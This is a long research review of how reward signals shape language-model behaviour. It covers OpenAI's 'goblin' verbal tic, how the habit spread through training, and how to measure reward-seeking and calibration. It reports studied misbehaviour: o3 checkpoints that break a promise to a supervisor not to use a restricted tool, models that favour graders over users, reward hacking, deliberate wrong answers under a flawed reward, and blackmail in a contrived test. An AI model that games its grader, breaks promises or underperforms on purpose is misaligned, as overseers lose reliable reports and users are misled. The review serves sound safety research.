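Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI began counting its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

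Changes in rare words are hard to detect before release. If a word appears in one answer out of 10,000, a developer needs about 96,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 175% rise. The answers to a few hundred test prompts would usually not include the word. Records of real use are large enough, but users and their topics also change between releases, so it helps to run the same large set of prompts on both versions.

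The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which responses mentioned goblins. One of the personalities ChatGPT offered, "Nerdy", had instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion for the word would have spread more evenly. That is sensible, but it doesn't yet show that a reward was the cause. A model instructed to be playful will use more playful metaphors even if training never rewarded them, and people who choose a Nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games.

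### Comparing scores for the same task

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers containing neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to answers with either word.

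If creatures made no difference, this would happen in about half the datasets. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). With 21 independent datasets, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time, and less often with more datasets. The association is therefore probably real. Its size is unknown, because a dataset counts as positive whether the reward gap is 0.01 or 1, and training amplifies those two gaps very differently.

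The comparison also can't distinguish a reward for creatures from a reward for playful answers that happened to contain creatures. Either reward would make creatures more common, but they need different fixes. If the signal rewards playfulness in general, a developer who penalises goblins may get some other tic instead. OpenAI did find raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the model's tics, although a reward for creatures would explain those too. A developer could find out which reward is responsible by replacing each goblin with an equally playful image that has no creature in it, such as a sulking printer, and scoring both versions.

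### How the habit spread

A third of the "goblin" mentions came from responses without the Nerdy instructions, even though OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only to responses with them. The company therefore tracked both kinds of response during training. As creature mentions rose in the Nerdy responses, they rose by nearly the same proportion in the others. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy responses to the rest.

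Shared weights could explain why the proportions matched. A language model computes a number for every possible next token and converts them into probabilities. If training adds 1.1 to the number for "goblin" in every context, the word becomes about three times as likely wherever it was rare, because e^1.1 is about 3. Nerdy answers would still use the word far more often than other answers, but its rate would rise by about the same factor in both. OpenAI reports no test of this mechanism, and another reward that favoured creatures in ordinary answers could produce the same pattern.

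More serious habits can spread in a similar way. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an open 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that learned to cheat for reward also behaved badly on separate evaluations. How badly it behaved depended on the training setup.

Mentions of goblins also spread from one model to the next. Developers reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for a later model to imitate. When playful answers that mention goblins earn high rewards, the model writes more of them, and some end up among those examples. OpenAI searched the examples that GPT-5.5 was trained to imitate and found many with goblins and gremlins.

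A KL penalty gives little protection against this loop, because by the next round the reference model has already learned to imitate the previous tuned model. Suppose the word "goblin" starts in 0.1% of answers, the reward triples its odds in each round, and the next model imitates the result perfectly. The word then appears in 0.3%, 0.9% and 2.6% of answers. In the exponential formula, three rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(r/β) three times, which is the same as one round with β cut to a third. Each model differs only moderately from its predecessor, but the distance from the first model keeps growing. Real imitation data also includes text from other sources, which would slow the growth, but a developer should still compare new models with a fixed old version as well as with the last release.

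### What the repairs did

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. We can learn almost nothing about the model itself from that drop, because total goblin mentions would fall by about 66% with no change to any weight if the 2.5% of responses that had been Nerdy mentioned goblins only as often as the rest.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction against it to Codex's standing prompt. The instruction suppresses the words in Codex but doesn't remove the habit from the model. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

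The other two repairs apply to training. OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins. That stops the signal from reinforcing the habit but does not undo what earlier models learned or wrote. OpenAI also filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, to stop later models from copying them. The April report gives no results from a model trained after both changes.

There is some reason to doubt that filtering the training examples will remove a fault. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had been through imitation training only: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Removing the examples that showed a trait often worked surprisingly poorly. Date confusion and blackmail came largely from the teacher, the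 model that had written the answers for Gemini to imitate. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher answer them removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not.

One possible reason is that mild versions of a trait escape the filter. Another is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text written by a closely related model. Neither necessarily applies to goblins, which are much easier to search for than a tendency to blackmail. But if the filter fails, the results for Gemini suggest that it may help to have a model without the habit rewrite the answers.

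### What would establish the cause

OpenAI's evidence makes it likely that the Nerdy reward contributed to the model's habit of mentioning goblins. Among answers to the same task, the reward favoured those that mentioned creatures. The habit was strongest where that reward applied, and it grew elsewhere at the same time. The evidence doesn't show how much of the growth came from this reward, from other rewards or from reused answers.

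A developer could measure the reward's effect by training the same starting model three times: with the Nerdy reward, without it, and with the reward but no Nerdy answers in the later imitation data. Comparing the first two runs would give the total effect of the reward, and comparing the first and third would give the part that came through the imitation data. Each run would need to be repeated with several random seeds. OpenAI reports no such experiment, which would be expensive with a large commercial model. Testing a smaller model could show whether the mechanism works, but not how strong it was in GPT-5.5.

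Outsiders can run this kind of test only when a developer publishes the training data and intermediate versions of the model. Ai2, the institute that develops the open Olmo models, reported in September 2026 on such an investigation by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Preference training had improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this increase in compliance to individual comparisons in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one did not. It then altered the data and tested whether this reduced the problem while preserving the general improvement.

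Before the full training run, Goodfire's method predicts which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen, so it can reveal changes that nobody thought to measure. One was a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. OpenAI, by contrast, started counting goblins because one employee had noticed them.

Published checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, can narrow down when a trait appeared. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* tracks how often Olmo writes in its reasoning that it may be taking a test. The rate was about 1% in pretraining. It rose substantially at the imitation stage, collapsed when the developers trained the model directly on comparisons, and rose again during reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Looking at only the first and last versions would have missed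 the fall. The rate roughly doubled between two versions that differed only by about three more weeks of this reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the stage was responsible.

### Dividing the pressure on a trait among its causes

The goblin case was easier to trace because a single reward stood out. In other cases, several parts of training may push a trait in different directions, and researchers mostly argue about them qualitatively. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers from Apollo, an AI safety organisation, worked on it with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested it across different training pipelines and models. They want to identify the pressures behind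 misaligned traits so that developers can change the training instead of suppressing the symptoms.

A developer can make a cruder calculation from the covariance formula. Training usually adds several reward signals together, and covariances add too. Under weak pressure, each signal's contribution to the change in a trait's share is therefore

p(1 − p) × weight of the signal × reward gap under that signal / β

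where p is the trait's current share of answers.

Suppose 1% of answers contain a creature and β = 1. A helpfulness reward with weight 1 has a gap of 0.1 in favour of creatures, a personality reward with weight 0.5 has a gap of 0.8, and a brevity reward with weight 1 has a gap of −0.2 because the metaphors take up space. These rewards contribute about +0.1, +0.4 and −0.2 percentage points, so the share of answers with creatures rises by about 0.3 points. Without the personality reward, it would fall by about 0.1 points. A developer who looked only at the total would not see that the brevity reward was limiting the increase, and might make the problem worse by lowering that reward's weight. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the GPT-4o update, in which new signals weakened one that had restrained sycophancy.

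The datasets' contributions add up, each weighted by how often training uses that dataset. A share such as 76.2% is therefore not enough by itself, because a few heavily used datasets with large negative gaps could outweigh many with small positive gaps.

The calculation covers one short stretch of training, so the developer would have to repeat it at successive checkpoints. It counts only the rewards applied to the prompts being studied, so it can help detect behavior that has spread from other prompts. For answers without the Nerdy instructions, the Nerdy reward adds nothing to the predicted change. If the other rewards predict a rise of 0.1 points and the developer observes a rise of 0.5, the remaining 0.4 must come from another source, such as shared weights or imitation data, or from errors in the estimate.

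### Models that aim at the grader

Comparing scores works for goblins because they are visible in the answer. It can't distinguish a model that tries to help the user from one that tries to please whatever is scoring it, because both write the same answers and earn the same scores as long as the scorer rewards helpful answers.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second disposition reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, an automatic scorer in a test or a monitor after release. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one example, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but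 a stray block of text showed that a grader rewarded even ones.

Some models openly discuss graders in their written reasoning, but that reasoning is an incomplete guide to the cause of a fault. In targeted tests, two o3 checkpoints discussed graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took the action the grader favoured in 39% to 42%. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt is also an unreliable test, because a capable model may infer that it is being tested and behave well for that reason.

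Højmark and colleagues instead changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. The documents for one copy implied that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a repeated step in Python) while users prefer for-loops (a longer way). The documents for the other copy implied the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

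grader gap = share of list comprehensions when the grader likes them − share when the grader likes for-loops

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that is affected by neither preference has a gap near zero, and one that follows the users' preference has a negative gap.

Using a second copy and giving users the opposite preference to the grader's rules out simpler explanations. If one copy had read only that graders like comprehensions, it might use more of them because the documents kept mentioning them, or because it assumed that users like them too. Here both copies read about both styles, and pleasing the grader meant going against the user. The researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation in place of users.

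Over o3's training, the average grader gap across 14 coding evaluations trended upwards, although the trend varied between evaluations. The gap between pairs of authorities that did not include the grader stayed comparatively flat. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, every gap should have widened, so better absorption alone probably does not explain the increase.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its task without the tool. One copy had learned that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

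| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time, so the documents about finishing the task barely changed its behaviour, while the ones about honesty changed it greatly. The early checkpoint became more honest after reading either set, probably because both drew attention to honesty. None of these rates describes the o3 that OpenAI released.

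To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to defer to a different authority: users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion article, reports that the measure correctly identified each version's favoured authority on short Python tasks. Redwood Research had separately trained a version of the same model to cheat for reward, and that version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The gap changed much less in a cheating version of Kimi K2.5, which fitted Redwood's impression that this model had learned the habit less deeply.

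This is good evidence that the measure detects something real and that o3 became more reward-seeking during the run, but it doesn't identify the reward responsible. To identify it, a developer would have to start from an early checkpoint, continue training with different sets of rewards, and compare the grader gaps.

Not every model trained on automatic rewards shows the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform. In *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, which supports the second possibility. The proposed reason is that working out what the grader rewards helps on nearly all tasks, while a habit such as writing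 longer answers helps only on some. The documents may also have changed Olmo's beliefs less than o3's. So far, the upward trend has been found in only one training run at one company.

### When the grader is a flawed reward model

Reward-seeking matters more because real reward models overrate flattery, padding or confident mistakes on some prompts, and a reward-seeking model has the same reason to exploit all of these flaws. If training makes an ordinary model sycophantic, it agrees with users too often, and a developer can measure how often. A reward-seeking model may instead agree when it predicts that a reward model will score agreement highly, and correct the user when it recognises a sycophancy test, so the test would understate its sycophancy.

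Repairing the reward model may also achieve less than it appears to. If the developer lowers the score for agreement and trains again, a reward-seeking model can learn that graders now prefer corrections. It will behave better wherever it expects that grader, but the grader's preference gives it no reason to correct the user when it believes nobody is scoring the conversation. Højmark and colleagues argue more generally that training against misbehaviour may change only what the model believes its graders reward.

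The two-copy method could test for this directly. A developer who has corrected a bias towards agreement could teach one copy of the tuned model that graders reward agreement while users want corrections, and teach the other that graders reward corrections while users want agreement. If the copies then agree with mistaken users 12% and 10% of the time, respectively, the model's honesty depends little on what it has learned about graders. If the rates are 70% and 10%, the correction has probably taught the model what its grader rewards and left it prone to flatter users whenever it has learned that graders reward flattery.

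## Telling users how far to trust an answer

Even a well-tested model gives some wrong answers, and its users need to know which answers to check. Including a confidence estimate with each answer could help. But reward models often give lower scores to answers that express doubt, so training can lead the model to leave these estimates out.

### Reward models penalise doubt

Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models on answers that began "The answer is..." and on the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think..." A hedge on a wrong answer is useful because it prompts the user to check. A good reward model would therefore rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong ones. All five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it fell by 22.6% on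 average.

The researchers then removed the hedging direction from the activations, as they had done for length. Reward models still scored the direct version higher on questions where they could already identify the correct answer, but they now scored the hedged version higher on questions they got wrong. The models evidently contained some information about when they were likely to be wrong, which the penalty on hedging had masked.

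In another test, Fein and colleagues attached a low, medium or high confidence label to each correct answer. They measured how strongly a reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the same correction lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10, but halving the correction's strength raised it to 0.33. A developer would have to tune the strength for each reward model.

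The penalty for hedging isn't inevitable. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility, and the resulting model hedged too much. Fein and colleagues didn't train any language models, so their results don't show how much the penalty affects the answers users see.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, made two copies of each answer and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. Reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. The researchers also asked published chat models to rate their own confidence. Before preference tuning, the ratings were spread across the scale, and afterwards most were near the top.

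The paper describes ordinary PPO as making calibration worse, but its own training runs look less clear at first. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. For Llama 3 8B, this error fell in nine of twelve comparisons with the starting model. On maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26.

The improvement came from accuracy on those problems, which rose from 55% to 74%. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By that calculation, average stated confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. It also rose in the other eleven comparisons, though never by much more than two points. In most comparisons, accuracy rose more than confidence did, so calibration error fell.

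Those runs didn't ask the model to state its confidence during training, so the reward model had little chance to reward high ratings. Leng and colleagues repeated the training, adding a request for a confidence rating to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The trained model then had a higher calibration error than the starting model in nine of twelve comparisons. On science questions answered without written reasoning, the ratings' score for telling right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.61 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

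The researchers tried two remedies. One was to fine-tune the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that people had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward:

new reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

The answer is scored without its confidence rating. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores 1 above the running average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 below loses 0.8. On the same science questions, the remedies reduced calibration error to about 0.03, from 0.07 with ordinary PPO.

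Neither remedy needs a set of correct answers, which makes both inexpensive but also limits them. The formula uses the reward model's score to determine whether confidence is deserved. If the reward model overrates agreement with a user's mistake, the formula gives extra reward for stating that mistake with certainty.

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, deliberately rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. Despite the paper's title, calibration did not collapse. Calibration error on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38 against the original model and 0.41 against one tuned on correct trivia answers).

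Sahoo's result doesn't contradict those of Leng and colleagues. Sahoo measured the probabilities the model gave to options A to D, not the confidence it expressed in words, and training can change one without the other. The training was also short, and Qwen3-8B had not adopted the planted answers in two of three sample prompts before training.

### Paying for honest confidence

When a developer has an answer key, the reward can directly encourage a model to state its confidence honestly. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't do this. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives 0.6 on average, whatever confidence it states, so the reward gives it no incentive to admit doubt or to say that it doesn't know when it could guess.

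Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. For the model that is right 60% of the time, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
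| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.32 |

If p is the chance that an answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the average reward for a given answer is highest when the model states its actual chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

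Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets:

| Reward in training | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error |
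|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness-only reward, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100%, so the model must have claimed near-certainty on almost every question. The new reward nearly eliminated the error on questions similar to those in training and lowered accuracy by about one point. On maths it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10. On the other datasets the error was less than half that of correctness-only training, but confidence and accuracy still typically differed by 21 points, which is a large gap. A developer can't assume that a model trained to report its confidence honestly on one subject will do so on another.

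The details of the reward matter a great deal. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared a range of reward functions on three small models. One version doubled the squared-error term. The best average reward for a real attempt is then p(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative whenever p is below one half, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model earns more on hard questions by giving wrong answers on purpose.

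That is roughly what happened. These are the accuracies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs:

| Reward in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus squared error, nothing for correctness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

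Some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Doubling the penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult maths problems, even on the easiest questions, but did little harm on another maths set. A developer who had tested the doubled penalty only on the second set would have missed the problem.

Training only for correctness generally left the models most overconfident. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse, without giving the model a reason to fail on purpose. A developer of a medical assistant might want the heavier penalty on overconfidence. But the reward that most favoured caution cut accuracy on the easiest of the difficult maths problems from 53% to 33%, so a reward that gives the model no reason to fail on purpose can apparently still make learning harder.

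All these methods require someone to know which answers are right, so they suit factual questions, maths and code but help little when a user wants advice about a job or a quarrel.

### How often current models guess

The leading models differ greatly in whether they decline to answer questions they can't answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports a hallucination rate for each model. This is the share of the questions the model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none.

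The lowest rate on the test is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and GPT-6.2 Astra is second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But Fable 5.2 seems to guess far more often than the two Gemini models. Its net score is 67, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If so, it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

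A model with a high rate can still be right in most of the answers it gives. By the same calculation, only about 13% of the answers Fable 5.2 gave were wrong. A model that knew half the answers and guessed on 4% of the other questions would be wrong in about 4% of the answers it gave, but would leave nearly half the questions unanswered. Which model is better depends on whether the user can check the answers.

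These rates describe finished products and don't show the cause. Reward models may contribute, but so may rewards based only on correctness, training data, instructions and the effort setting. The rates also aren't comparable with those from before late October, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### What users do with expressed doubt

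An honest statement of confidence helps only if users act on it well. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and users accept 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. If a warning lowers both rates to 60%, users reject 6 more wrong answers but also 14 more right ones. They rely on the model less, but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To help with that, the warning would have to lower the acceptance rate for wrong answers more than the rate for right ones.

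*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared ways of showing users how uncertain a model's answer is. The analysis covered 192 people in the United States, all with at least an undergraduate degree and no medical job, after excluding 83 others who failed screening or attention checks. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the most uncertain words.

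| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI by about six points, whether the AI was right or wrong. The step-by-step scores made people check less. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group without a display, and followed fewer links. Both the single score and the step-by-step scores made people less confident in their own final answers.

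This result doesn't prove that confidence displays can't work. The scores came from the model and were probably overconfident, and the researchers deliberately mixed high and low uncertainty across the questions, so the scores may have given people little information about which answers were right. The study was also small. With 48 people per group, each seeing four right answers and four wrong ones, it could reliably detect an improvement in telling them apart only if the improvement exceeded roughly 18 percentage points. The study does show that adding detail to today's uncertainty estimates doesn't guarantee that people will use answers more carefully.

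Wording seems to matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers. An impersonal version, "there is an uncertainty, but...", was less effective. *U-Lens* (2026) reviews other studies in which expressions of doubt changed users' trust, their agreement with the model and how well they did the task.

Current models generally don't use such phrases well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites one study in which models hedged little because they favored decisive answers, and another in which their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

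Readers may also misunderstand a hedge that the model uses consistently. If a model writes "probably" for answers that are right 60% of the time and readers take it to mean 80%, they will trust those answers too much. A developer therefore has to measure how readers interpret hedges. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), people read hedges that models had written in seven languages and judged what range of confidence each one expressed. With such data, a developer could choose the phrase for each language whose usual interpretation matches the model's accuracy.

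Training can also target how readers react to an answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that adds a simulated listener who accepts or rejects each answer. The model earns a reward when the listener accepts a correct answer and a penalty when the listener accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one. This is the right goal, but the method depends on the simulated listener behaving like real users.

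Explanations are a less promising remedy. Villavicencio and colleagues cite studies in which explaining the AI's answer didn't reduce overreliance or even increased it. In another study they cite, showing people each step of the model's work made them more critical but overloaded them, and their results didn't improve. This fits the finding by Wen and colleagues that reinforcement learning can make a model's arguments for wrong answers more convincing, since a persuasive explanation is useful only to someone who can spot its flaws.

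### What a confidence score leaves out

Even if a model stated its confidence accurately and in words everyone understood, users wouldn't know whether training it with another, equally good reward model would have changed its advice.

Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to a brother who failed to repay an earlier loan, and the reference model recommends lending in half of its answers and refusing in the other half. Five reward models fit the raters' comparisons equally well but give different reward gaps in favour of lending: −0.6, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. With β = 1/3, the exponential formula predicts that the five tuned models would recommend lending 14%, 43%, 65%, 82% and 94% of the time.

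If the developer happens to release the last of these, it will tell nearly everyone who asks to lend the money. A user who asks again will probably get the same answer and may take the consistency as a sign that the advice is sound. But a chatbot trained with the first reward model would usually have advised against the loan.

Asking the released model how sure it is won't reveal the reward model's errors or uncertainty. Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to their brother. The released model might correctly estimate a 40% chance that he will repay, and comparing many such estimates with what later happened would show whether they are well calibrated. But whether a 40% chance is good enough depends on how much weight to give to money, loyalty and family peace. The reward model's scores help set that weight during training, and there are no known correct answers to check it against.

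An answer can also be unreliable when reward uncertainty is low. All five tuned models might confidently name the same wrong town as a minor poet's birthplace because they learned the mistake from the same text. The user should still check the answer, even though changing the reward model wouldn't change it.

The methods compared in *RewardUQ* can put bounds on a reward model's scores, but users can't interpret those scores. Chatbots also usually answer without running a reward model. To tell users about reward uncertainty, a developer has to either work out in advance where it changes the advice or run several reward models while the user waits.

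### Ways to tell users about the reward

**Notices about known biases.** A developer can measure a released model's biases and tell users how to allow for them. Suppose tests show that the model agrees with 95% of users who are right about some factual matter and 60% of those who are wrong. If half of the users are right, a user the model agrees with has a 61% chance of being right, while one it disagrees with has only an 11% chance. The developer can therefore warn users that the model's agreement is weak evidence that they are right, and that its disagreement deserves much more weight.

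The evidence on such notices is indirect. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limitations reduced excessive trust. They also note that people often accept wrong answers even though the major chatbots all carry a warning about mistakes. A specific notice should be more useful than a general one because people would know which answers to doubt, but neither observation tests that. In the simulations of delusional spiralling, users who suspected the chatbot of sycophancy were safer but still at risk. Such a notice also describes only the model the developer released, so users can't learn from it what another reward model would have produced.

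To decide which subjects need a warning, the developer could take a few hundred questions on each, have every reward model in an ensemble choose the best of several answers to each question, and count how often the chosen answers recommend different things. If the recommendations differ on 2% of geography questions and 40% of questions about family disputes, the chatbot could warn users who ask about family disputes. The warning might say, "Equally well-tested versions of this assistant often give different advice on questions like this." Subjects probably differ this much, since the ten reward heads that Banerjee and colleagues trained disagreed far more about chat answers than about reasoning.

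Such warnings take little effort because the developer does the work once. They are also crude, since some family disputes have an obvious answer, and people may stop reading a warning that appears in every personal conversation. The closest thing Villavicencio and colleagues tested was a single score for a whole answer, which made people less sure of themselves but no better at rejecting wrong answers. That is a reason to test a subject warning before relying on it, though the two differ because a low score suggests that the answer may be false, while a subject warning suggests that the user's own values should decide.

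Reward models that share a bias will agree with each other and trigger no warning, so an answer without a warning may still be unreliable. The developer needs separate notices for known biases, but neither the warnings nor the notices cover a shared bias that nobody has found.

Instead of giving a percentage, the chatbot could show users how its reward models disagree. It could generate 16 answers, for example, find the one each reward model scores highest, and show two of these if their recommendations differ. A user deciding whether to lend to an unreliable brother would then see a full case for lending and a full case for refusing, which would give them reasons to weigh that a percentage doesn't.

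This method requires 16 answers and 80 scores for every question, so a developer might use it only for subjects with a lot of disagreement. The chatbot would also have to ignore differences in wording, which may explain many of the cases where Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models chose different answers.

Another risk is that people will pick the more flattering answer, which participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues tended to prefer, and believe they chose impartially. None of the studies that Villavicencio and colleagues describe compares one recommendation with two conflicting ones, so they provide no evidence about which effect would be stronger.

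Developers can train a model to abstain from answering factual questions when its chance of being right is too low. Tan and colleagues describe a scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer scores −3. A model with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.6 by answering and should abstain, while one with an 80% chance would average 0.2 and should answer.

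This approach has been tested more directly than the other three, at least on factual questions. Some Gemini models have low guessing rates, which shows that a leading model can often avoid guessing. Experiments by Tan and colleagues show that a badly designed reward can make a model give up on questions it could have answered.

For advice, the threshold would have to be based on disagreement between reward models instead of the chance of being right. If at least two of five reward models favour each side, the chatbot might set out the considerations instead of making a recommendation. Users would not get a direct answer in exactly the cases where the comparisons don't support one. A developer who wants this behaviour has to reward it explicitly, because a reward model that penalises hedging would probably train it away.

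Any of these notices could lower trust in good and bad advice alike, so a trial has to measure trust in each separately. A developer could collect questions for which experienced advisers agree that one answer is sound and another is harmful. Volunteers would then see one of the answers, with or without the notice, and say whether they would follow that answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement in how well volunteers distinguish sound answers from harmful ones, the trial would need about 600 independent judgements of sound answers and 600 of harmful ones in each group. That is more than three times as many as Villavicencio and colleagues had. Where advisers disagree about which answer is sound, researchers can still test whether people who saw the notice understood that the recommendation depended on a choice the developer had made.

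## Telling developers and regulators what the reward model got wrong

Many people use a tuned model through a product built by another company. A company that builds a homework tutor on someone else's model can do more about a reward bias than a pupil can. It can shuffle the answer options in a multiple-choice question, instruct the model to check a claim before agreeing with it, or add tests where the bias is strongest. But it has to know about the bias first, and the companies that tune models publish little about the rewards they use.

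### What other developers need to know

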